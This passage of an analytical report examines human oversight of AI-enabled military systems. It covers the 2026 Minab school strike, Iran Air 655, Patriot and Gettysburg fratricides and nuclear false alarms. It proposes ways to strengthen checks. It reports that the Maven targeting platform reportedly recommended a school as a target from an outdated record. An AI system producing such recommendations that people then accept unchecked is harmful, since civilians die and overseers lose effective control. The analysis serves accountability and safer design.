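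*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) treats judgment as a limited resource that fatigue, stress and too many decisions use up and rest restores. Wood and Rebera describe a commander who can handle the current threat but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. She might let a system launch interceptors at incoming missiles on its own so she can concentrate on other decisions. They recommend using AI whose workings users can't inspect only when it clearly improves the situation, and choosing more predictable software or help from other people where possible.

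They identify a problem that averages such as 72 seconds per decision don't show, which is that the 500th decision of a shift may be worse than the fifth even if it gets the same time. But they don't measure how quickly judgment declines, and they rely on commanders to recognise their own limits, though they acknowledge that small lapses can go unnoticed. A fixed limit on working hours is cruder but doesn't require tired officers to judge their own condition.

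### Making the checks more effective

The simplest improvement is to show the age of the data beside every recommendation. In the Gaza case, a screen could have shown "last reported at home seven hours ago". A warning is easy to ignore, so software could also block approval when the data is too old, until someone checks the target again. The age limit might be a few minutes for a launcher and several months for a bridge. Blocking approval would sometimes let a real target escape, so a commander might keep the power to override the block, and the software could record each override.

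Displaying uncertainty is harder. A confidence score of 87 per cent helps only if the developers have tested it under similar conditions, and the cadets' response to the "extensively tested" label shows that people may trust a label that gives them no information about the particular answer. Written explanations can mislead too, and CSET warns that language models can invent justifications and make users more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. It would be more useful to show the original image, the evidence against the recommendation and what information the software lacks. Staff could also record their own answer before seeing the software's, which takes longer but shows where the two differ.

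A second person can catch mistakes that the first one misses, especially if neither knows the other's answer. If each checker misses 20 per cent of bad recommendations and they work independently, both will miss only 4 per cent. But if the second checker sees the first one's approval and accepts it without checking half the time, both will miss 12 per cent. They may also both be wrong for the same reason, such as an old map.

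A second, independent check takes more labour and rejects some good targets. If each checker wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good recommendations and both must approve, 81 per cent of good recommendations pass. A commander could reserve the second check for attacks on buildings or places where civilians may be present, and use a single check for a lone vehicle in an empty desert.

Limiting the workload protects the time for all these checks. If each case needs ten minutes, a team of 20 can handle 120 an hour, and the software should not send the team more than that. Extra cases would have to wait, go to another team or expire. Many commanders would find that hard to accept during a battle, but without a limit the team can keep up only by checking each case less carefully. The lawyers and approving officers also need limits, or the analysts will pass the overload on to them.

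Armed forces can test whether the checks work by adding known mistakes to the recommendations in an exercise. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the staff's approval adds a lot if they catch 95 of them but is close to a formality if they catch only five. Repeating the test with 72 seconds per case, with ten minutes, and at the end of a long shift would show how much time the staff need. During real operations, records of the time spent on each case and the reasons for rejecting recommendations would help investigators, although a low rejection rate could mean that the software is good or that nobody is checking it properly.

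## Outdated records in a fast process: the 2026 strikes on Iran

People who check a recommendation usually compare it with a stored record of the target. If that record is out of date, they can follow every step and still approve an attack on the wrong target. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A US target database still listed the building as part of the naval base next door, although it had become a school about ten years earlier.

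### How a target record is made and kept

A target record begins when an analyst identifies a place that US forces might attack, such as a barracks or a missile store. The analyst enters its location, function and the evidence for both in a database run by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* explains that each entry has a "basic encyclopedia" number and that one organisation is responsible for keeping the entry up to date. For the Minab site, that organisation was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command.

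The main database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database. The DIA is replacing MIDB with a more automated system, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), but is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old.

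To update a record from a new satellite image, someone has to notice what has changed, work out what the change means and enter it under the right number. This is harder when only part of a site changes. The empty piers and car parks of an abandoned naval base are easy to see, but if the navy gives up only one building, the rest of the base still matches the record. A reviewer who checks only whether the site is still a naval base will correctly conclude that it is, and may miss the change.

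### Why faster processing does not make a record current

If a staff bases a target on a seven-year-old image and takes two days to process it, software that does the same work in two seconds reduces the age of the information by less than 0.1 per cent.

The chance that a record is wrong grows with its age. In an invented example, 1 per cent of the sites in a database change their use each year. Among 1,000 records that nobody has checked for seven years, about 68 are wrong, compared with about ten if staff had checked them all a year ago. Most of the mistakes may be harmless, such as a barracks that is now an army warehouse. But if one in 20 of the 68 has become a school, a clinic or a block of flats, the list contains three or four such sites. A force that works through the list in a day instead of a month has less time to discover the mistakes before it attacks.

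Speed helps if staff use it to recheck the sites. Software that compares last week's image of every target with an older one could find many changes that analysts have no time to look for. Using software this way would save more lives than using it to produce the strike order a few minutes sooner.

### The first days of the campaign

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and had struck a total of 5,500 by 11 March, according to the Washington Post. That is an average of about 400 a day after the first day. By its own count, Israel struck another 3,400. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, puts total US strikes at 13,500 and says that Maven supported almost all of them.

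The first day was the busiest partly because the two militaries had prepared for it. Israel's military said they had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. The United States had been compiling targets in Iran for decades and added hundreds more in the final weeks. So old records were probably most common among the targets of the first few days, before staff had to find new targets.

The Post reports that during the planning, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said it also helped choose the weapons. The platform included Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Claude's job as scanning and summarising documents.

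The Decoder reports that Maven and Claude "suggested" about 1,000 targets on the first day, close to the number that US forces struck. "Suggested" could mean that the software found sites nobody had listed, or that it ranked sites near the top of a list people had compiled years earlier, and public accounts of the campaign rarely make clear which.

Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. A three-star commander usually approves such targets after lawyers review them. Cooper's statement doesn't show how much time these people had or whether anyone had looked at a recent image of each site.

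### From naval building to school

The naval compound in Minab was a deliberate target, meaning that staff had selected it in advance. The timeline below combines the accounts already mentioned with Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails*, a reconstruction by the Associated Press (AP), and Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

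| Date | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A fence separates the building from the base. Workers remove watchtowers, open three public entrances and paint a sports field on the asphalt | Just Security |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth | Washington Post |
| 2019 | An analyst notes that the building appears to be a school, in a tool with no link to the target database | The Decoder |
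| After 2019 | Analysts review the site several more times, but nobody updates the database | The Decoder |
| Before the war | Senior commanders bypass warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran is severely out of date | Cohen |
| 28 February, about 9:40 | The first bombs fall on Tehran, and the school later starts calling parents | AP |
| 10:15 | State media announce that schools are closing | AP |
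| Between 10:30 and 11:30 | Missiles hit the school | UN mission |

Old imagery alone does not explain the mistake. The New York Times reported that the images used for the target were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the fence, the entrances and the play area were in place. A journalist cited by Gizmodo said colourful murals were also visible on Google Earth at least eight years before the strike. An analyst who looked closely at a 2019 image could have recognised a school, and one apparently did, but nobody had changed the database label, which was older than the image.

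The analyst's finding also did not reach the people choosing targets. A US official told AP that they did not know the building was a school. The 2019 observation was correct, but it was of no use to them because they had no way to see it.

Cohen's sources said that senior commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The warnings were about the age of the intelligence and did not identify the building as a school, so the commanders may not have known that they risked hitting one. If the account is right, though, they knew that some of the information was old enough to need rechecking.

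There was little reason to hurry with this building, which had stood there for over a decade and, unlike a mobile launcher that may leave within minutes, could not move. Cooper later told Congress that the school was on an active cruise missile base, although Al-Monitor (2026) also reports that archived copies of the school's website place it beside the compound. An opening attack does have to hit missiles before their crews can move them, but that doesn't explain why the building next to the missile stores could not wait.

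The time of the strike is uncertain. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45, but witnesses put it later. A teacher told reporters that the first missile hit at about 11:16, and a father said he arrived at 11:20, just before the attack, after a call ten minutes earlier. UN investigators counted two hits on the school, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved. Other reports mention three hits.

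### How many people died

Iranian officials and state media first gave higher figures, and journalists continued to repeat them after the local prosecutor had announced a lower one.

| Source | Deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child |
| Airwars (2026) | At least 157 | All identified by name, including 123 children |
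| OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), March | At least 165 | Described as civilians |
| Amnesty International (2026), March | 168 | Over 100 children |
| Senator Schiff's office (2026), July | At least 175 | About 120 children, in a letter citing press reports |
| Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026), May | About 180 | No breakdown |

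The two lowest figures come from the most detailed investigations. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that rescuers could not at first identify about 40 per cent of the bodies, and the prosecutor reduced the official count from 168 to 156 after further investigation, including DNA tests. Airwars conducted a separate investigation using public sources and reached nearly the same number. AP's upper estimate is 168.

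### What part AI played

In March, former military officers and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said analysts had missed small changes in satellite images and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. They also said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and the Minab compound was neither. A former senior defence official similarly told the Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list.

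Later reports gave AI a larger role. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported on 15 October that the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI. Crust News is strongly critical of the administration, and its account is second-hand. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed a person made the final decision.

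| Account | Source of the mistake | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Former officers, March | Analysts missed the change or did not record it | None in causing the mistake |
| Los Angeles Times investigation | A note in an unlinked tool, and reviews that changed nothing | Fast targeting software relied on old databases |
| Bloomberg on the US inquiry, October | Flawed intelligence and out-of-date imagery | Staff relied on it too much |

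These accounts can all be true. People created the wrong label and left it in place. Maven could then have copied the label, ranked the site and presented it to staff who assumed somebody had checked it. Just Security argues that any software that reuses old target codes without verifying them can make an existing error look more reliable.

The inquiry's finding of "overreliance" is vague. It could mean that staff accepted a recommendation without opening the record behind it, or that commanders assigned fewer reviewers because they expected the software to find mistakes. Better training might help with the first problem, but only more reviewers or fewer targets would solve the second. The inquiry's full text might show which one occurred, especially if it includes how long anyone spent on this target and whether the warning that the record was out of date appeared on their screen.

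Outdated records caused similar mistakes long before Maven. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had used an old map. The case weakens the claim that AI was necessary for the Minab strike. AI may still have made a difference, because a staff that prepares 1,000 targets for one day can pass on many more outdated labels than a staff that prepares 50.

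Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But this argument assumes that someone asks the AI to check. Maven was already in use on 28 February and, if Bloomberg's reporting is right, it recommended the site.

### The inquiries

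A preliminary US assessment found within two weeks that the United States was at fault, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation. An officer from outside Central Command led it and submitted a report in April. Cooper told Congress in May that the investigation was "coming to an end" and called the case "more complex than the average strike". In July, 25 senators demanded the full report by the 20th.

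According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, although it had been almost finished for months. It was still unpublished on 23 October. The Pentagon, by contrast, took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

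The secrecy may also have kept useful information from the people still choosing targets. Assessment of a strike normally has three stages. Analysts completed the first two within a week, which was enough to show that US forces had hit the school. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts usually review all the relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" its interviews with those involved, so only a handful of officers could read them.

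A US official gave a different explanation, saying that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage because agencies that might have contributed to the strike should not investigate it. The concern is fair, since the DIA would have been reviewing its own database. But a short warning to every targeting team, such as "check any building on the edge of a compound", would not have required deciding who was at fault.

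The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran published its report on 17 September. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at the school and at a sports complex in the city of Lamerd. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings, and Central Command has denied responsibility for the Lamerd attack.

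YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile. Someone therefore chose those coordinates, but did not necessarily know the building was a school. The conclusion fits the account of an outdated record well, because an accurate missile will hit the wrong building if the record gives the wrong target. The mission nevertheless found that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence".

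### Where a check would have stopped the strike

At least five checks could have prevented the attack. The vetting times come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 standards, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Point | What would have worked | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 note | Copying it into the target database | Minutes |
| Later reviews of the site | Comparing each building with its label and correcting the record | About half an hour |
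| Target vetting | Asking several agencies to check the file against their own information | Ten working days, or 48 hours if urgent |
| The out-of-date warning | Checking the site again, or leaving it off the first day's list | About half an hour to check, almost none to leave it off |
| The last review, 24 to 48 hours before | Comparing new and old images and searching public maps | About half an hour |

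Leaving the school off the first day's list would have taken the least time but protected it only for that day. Copying the 2019 note into the database would have taken minutes and protected the school from every later plan that used the record.

Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it also asked outside agencies to vet them, which was optional. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check before the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Even if the agencies had voted, those that relied on the same database would have seen the same label. Vetting would have caught the error only if one of them had looked at the building again or found the 2019 note.

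Several other safeguards depended on the label. A lawyer reading a file about a naval building would have had no reason to object. Staff estimating civilian harm would have expected few civilians inside. The list of protected sites might have caught the error independently, but Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told AP that the list was well known to be out of date. He said staff cuts had stopped the centre's work on updating it. The Intercept (2026) reports that the centre shrank from 40 people to nine in 2025.

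Albergotti reports that in the last review, reviewers normally ask for a detailed computer comparison of images if they notice something odd. Reviewers with an old file would have noticed nothing odd and had no reason to ask. Running the comparison on every target would remove this problem.

Checking 1,000 targets at half an hour each would take 500 hours, which 25 analysts could do in two ten-hour days. That is a small addition to the thousands of hours that went into the target lists, and US planners had weeks to prepare. Finding the analysts may have been the harder problem. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism and that by 2017 he could barely find people for these jobs. He still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

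Software could have shortened the list of targets that needed a person's attention. Suppose it compared all 1,000 coordinates with public maps and found that 100 of them were within 100 metres of a school, clinic or mosque. Checking those 100 would take 50 hours, or ten hours each for five analysts. The comparison would miss civilian buildings that are not on any map, so it is a poor substitute for new images. But it would probably have flagged a school with a website and a business listing.

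Even if there had been no time for any of this, commanders could have held back every target whose intelligence was too old. If the 2016 rule on taking such targets off the list still applied, bypassing the warnings meant setting that rule aside. Some of the targets held back would have been real military sites, and their crews could have used the extra day to move weapons. That risk is usually small for fixed buildings, and commanders could have made exceptions one at a time.

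### Changes to Maven after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the platform. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from September, says Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information to the process and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

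These changes address the right problem, because they use fast software to check old records. The summary of Bloomberg's account gives no figures for how many outdated records the new version finds or how many correct ones it flags by mistake. A fair test would be to run it on a mix of old files, some on sites known to have changed and some on sites that have not, and count the outdated files it misses and the correct ones it flags.

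More warnings will achieve little if commanders can ignore them as easily as they reportedly did in February. If the software flags 200 of 1,000 targets and each takes half an hour to resolve, the staff must do 100 hours of work before the strikes can go ahead. Under pressure to start a campaign on time, someone will be tempted to approve the 200 targets anyway. Blocking approval of each flagged target until the staff resolve it would work better than displaying a warning.

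Maven also cannot correct the authoritative database. If it flags a listed barracks as a probable clinic, and an analyst agrees and rejects the target, the DIA's record still lists a barracks until the organisation responsible for that entry changes it. Another command, or the same command planning a different operation two years later, could start again from the wrong label. The 2019 note had the same weakness, because the correct information was in a different system from the official record.

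Letting the software change records by itself would be risky, because a wrong correction would spread to everyone who uses the database, and an enemy could protect a missile store by marking it as a school on a public map. It would be safer for Maven to send each proposed correction to the responsible organisation, with the evidence and a deadline for a reply. Until the organisation replied, every system that used the record could mark its label as disputed.

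## Decisions that allow only seconds or minutes

The school in Minab had stood there for years, so staff could have checked it. But a ship's captain with a missile coming over the horizon has a minute or two, which is too short for target vetting or legal advice. Commanders prepare for such cases by making most of the decision in advance. They choose the rules software uses to sort radar contacts, and they leave little or none of the decision for a person to make at the end.

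### From radar echo to launch

A radar sends out pulses and picks up their echoes. Software joins successive echoes into a track and calculates the object's height, speed and course. An identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends a coded radio signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. An aircraft that doesn't answer isn't necessarily hostile, because its equipment may have failed or the IFF system may lack the right codes.

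The software then compares the track with rules that people wrote beforehand. For example, a rule might label any fast object that descends towards the radar without answering as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The software ranks threats by how soon they will arrive, chooses an interceptor for each, and either recommends a launch or starts one.

The time left for a person is

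decision time = time until the last useful intercept − interceptor's flight time − time to build the track

Suppose a missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour appears 30 kilometres from a ship, two minutes before it would hit. The crew want to destroy it before it comes within five kilometres, which happens after 100 seconds. The radar needs 15 seconds to build a reliable track and the interceptor needs five to reach the missile, which leaves 80 seconds for the decision. If the captain wants time for a second shot, the first intercept has to happen about 15 kilometres out. The interceptor then flies for 15 seconds, and only 30 remain for the decision. If the missile is three times as fast, the crew have about 13 seconds to decide, even for a single shot.

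Large attacks leave even less time for each decision. Iran's retaliation at the start of the 2026 war included 770 ballistic missiles and more than 1,200 attack drones, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. If 12 missiles arrive together and one officer has 30 seconds to approve all the interceptors, the officer has an average of two and a half seconds for each decision.

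### Approval and veto

An operator is "in the loop" if they must approve each launch, and "on the loop" if they supervise software that will fire unless someone stops it. The two arrangements differ most when the operator does nothing. If a radio call distracts an officer for 20 seconds, a system that needs approval will hold its fire and may let a real missile through, while a system that allows ten seconds for a veto will fire and may hit an airliner.

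A veto is useful only if the operator can notice the problem, understand it and press the button before the countdown ends. Requiring the operator's approval is similarly weak if the operator has no time to check the label.

Commanders can allow automatic fire at some targets, such as ballistic missiles, and require approval for others, such as anything that might be an aircraft. This works only if the software can tell them apart. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, recommends switching between arrangements as the pace and the risk of escalation change, and requiring approval for decisions that commit a country to a course of action.

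Holding fire can also get people killed. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The US military then told its captains in the Persian Gulf that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In the 2026 war an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers in Kuwait, the deadliest attack on US forces since the war began, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*.

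### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, fourteen months after the attack on the Stark, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the US Navy's newest air defence system. The times below come from the US Department of Defense's official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

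| Period before the decision to fire | Length |
|---|---|
| Since the ship first detected the aircraft | 7 minutes 5 seconds |
| Since the captain learned of a possible threat | About 4 minutes |
| The captain's real window, as the aircraft came within ten miles | Less than 1 minute |
| Since the first false report that the aircraft was descending | 20 to 30 seconds |

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Early in the flight, an operator received an IFF signal that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had aimed the equipment at the airfield and had to move it by hand to follow a flight, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator never received the signal again, but the airliner remained labeled as an F-14. One officer suggested that it might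 be a commercial aircraft, but nobody followed up.

The airliner was climbing throughout and had passed 13,000 feet when the captain decided to fire. A petty officer reported, more and more loudly, that it was descending towards the ship, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air defence could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he passed the report on because he trusted the men who made it. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress discard facts that don't fit what they expect.

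Two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the last report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered repeated warnings and could have attacked from its true height. The captain had shown some restraint earlier, refusing a request to fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no fighter radar.

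In this case, which is often told as a warning about trusting machines, the sensor data was correct and the crew believed each other instead. It shows that accurate data can fail to reach a decision when the people passing it on are under stress and have already decided what is happening. The ship's large displays could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe wanted them to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Pentagon planned to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

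An automatic system might also have shot down the airliner. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and the crew had labelled this one "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone called it an F-14, so software with a rule to fire on such contacts would have fired too.

### The Patriot attacks on friendly aircraft

The crews of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, made a different mistake in the 2003 invasion of Iraq by trusting a label that was wrong. In the early hours of 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide.

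The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) identifies several causes. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have, and the descending Tornado fitted it. The aircraft's encrypted IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit might not have displayed. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other aircraft in the area. If the battery's crew had waited, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led the software to correct the label.

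US investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot. The battery mistook the aircraft for a ballistic missile and notified a higher headquarters, which also recorded it as a missile, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

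US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nine of them Iraqi missiles and two of them friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), written for the Army Research Laboratory, puts the error rate at 18 per cent. The rate is far lower as a share of friendly flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition sorties in the same 30 days, and Patriot units mistakenly fired on about one in 20,000 of them. Because there were more than 4,000 sorties for every missile, even that low rate made almost a fifth of the engagements wrong.

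Hawley found that tests had repeatedly shown Patriot mislabelling tracks, but crew training did not cover the problem. Crews learned routines, and the organisation's culture was "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." He warned against blaming operators too heavily for doing what the Army had taught them. Over 25 years, designers had changed the operators' job from operating the system to supervising it, without working out what a supervisor needed to know.

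This is strong evidence of over-reliance, but it doesn't show that sceptical crews would have done better overall. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of those missiles caused damage or deaths. A crew that waited whenever it had doubts might have saved the Tornado and then lost its own radar to a real anti-radiation missile. The board recommended giving operators more control, which helps only if they have information the software lacks. The crew that shot down the Tornado had neither the IFF codes nor a wider view of the airspace.

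### The USS Gettysburg

More than 20 years later, faulty identification and poor communication led to a similar mistake. Shortly before 2:30 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

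Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed and had tagged the two jets "unknown". Link 16, which should have shared the jets' positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The IFF system had a software fault that the sailors on duty did not know about and that the Navy later found on other ships. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the launches so that a helicopter could land.

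The Gettysburg fired both missiles in about a minute. After someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," the battle watch captain took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. Investigators judged that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given the information he had, a harsher verdict than Crowe gave on the Vincennes. They also blamed a lack of joint training, since the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its strike group.

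Such mistakes still happen. Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15Es in March 2026, and on 4 December a US aircraft downed an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). Central Command is still investigating the F-16's loss, so it is too early to know whether software contributed.

### Nuclear warning and the 1983 false alarm

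Nuclear warning systems allow more time than a ship's defences, but a mistake could kill millions. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast may take less than 15. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars pick up the missiles later in flight. Officers assess the data from both before a leader decides whether to respond.

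Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning at its highest level of reliability. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the command centre south of Moscow, reported it to his superiors as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he knew that the system was new. Ground radars detected nothing in the minutes that followed. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

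Petrov's reasoning resembles a base-rate calculation. Suppose a system gives a false alarm once in five years, while a real attack comes once in 1,000 years. An alarm then has about a 0.5 per cent chance of being real. If an independent radar also shows missiles, and does so in only one of every 100 false alarms, the chance rises to about a third, so the warning would still probably be false.

The incident shows that a person can use knowledge that designers left out of the software, but not that officers usually will. Most of what the public knows about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later. His decision alone did not prevent a war, since he had no authority to launch anything and his superiors could also have waited for data from the radars.

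Advocates of AI in warning systems argue that faster analysis would give leaders more time to think. Suppose missiles will arrive in 30 minutes, officers need 12 minutes to assess the warning, and forces need 10 to carry out a launch order. The leader has eight minutes to decide. If AI cuts the assessment to four minutes, the leader has 16.

Critics reply that governments may use the saved time to respond faster. Military planners could set an earlier launch deadline, or a rival that fears a quicker response could move its missiles closer. If the flight time fell to 15 minutes, the leader in the example would have one minute even with AI. A faster assessment also helps only if it is right, and the next false alarm may be of a kind missing from the model's training data.

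Both arguments assume that the leader must decide before the missiles land. A country whose submarines would survive an attack can wait and still retaliate, so protecting those submarines may give its leader more time than any software could.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle together in November 2024. These are political statements rather than a treaty with inspections. They also allow AI to shape the assessment a leader sees, so a person could make the final decision based on a machine's mistake.

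States also have a reason to weaken human control. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible if an automated system backs it, because people then have less chance to withdraw it.

### Whether the faster side wins

The case for speed is strong when acting first stops the other side from responding. A gun crew that fires first may destroy the opposing gun, and a drone that hits a launcher in the open stops it from firing. Annett extends the argument to whole campaigns, claiming that AI lets one side act so quickly that its opponent has fewer choices. The Cove argues that slow allies would lose influence because they would hold the United States back. It describes a "90-second war" in which a person who approves each decision becomes a bottleneck.

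The evidence for the 90-second figure is weak. According to an endnote in the article, it comes from projections by unnamed analysts, and neither the Pentagon nor Central Command has validated it. The article also states that people had at most 48 seconds to review each target in the first 12 hours of the war against Iran, but that figure is the average interval between 900 strikes and doesn't measure review time.

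A lead in speed also lasts only until the other side catches up. Suppose two rivals each take 60 minutes to respond to a reported attack, and it takes 45 minutes to discover that a report is false, so both would find the mistake in time. If one side cuts its response time to 30 minutes, it gains an advantage but can no longer catch a false report before responding. If the rival then does the same, the advantage disappears and neither side can catch false reports in time.

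Diplomacy also needs time. Annett sees an advantage in decision-making AI's ability to "compress opportunities for political intervention" by an adversary. But the adversary's leaders may need those opportunities to back down, and one's own leaders may need them to call off an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy at first leaned towards bombing the Soviet missile sites. After almost a week of discussion, he chose a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet Union time to reconsider. If his staff had brought him a finished strike plan within minutes, bombing might have been easier to choose, though it was the worse option.

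Speed is therefore most valuable in a fight that has already started, especially against weapons in flight. Its value is much less clear in a crisis that both governments want to end. The two situations are hard to keep separate, because a missile battery's mistake in the first minute can turn a crisis into a fight.

### Chinese military writing on Maven

Chinese officers are studying how fast the US military makes decisions and the weaknesses that come with that speed. *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (roughly, "The US military uses Maven to drive its shift to intelligent warfare"), by Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin, credits Maven with screening more than 1,000 key targets in Iran and cutting the kill chain to minutes. The article, carried by 中国军网 (China Military Online), appeared in the PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, in October 2026.

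They also list its problems. Jamming, built-up areas and deception greatly reduce its accuracy. When operations move fast, the volume of information may overload commanders and slow their decisions. Storing so much classified data in one place creates a security risk, and allies' data laws can easily disrupt sharing.

Zhang and Li rely on foreign press reports for Maven's use in combat, so they provide no independent evidence that the kill chain took minutes. A single newspaper article is also not enough to establish what Chinese commanders plan to do. If China accepted the article's account, its two obvious responses would be to build an equally fast system or to invest in decoys and jamming that cause the American system to make mistakes without slowing it down. The second may be cheaper, and it would make speed more dangerous for both sides.

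### Language models in simulated crises

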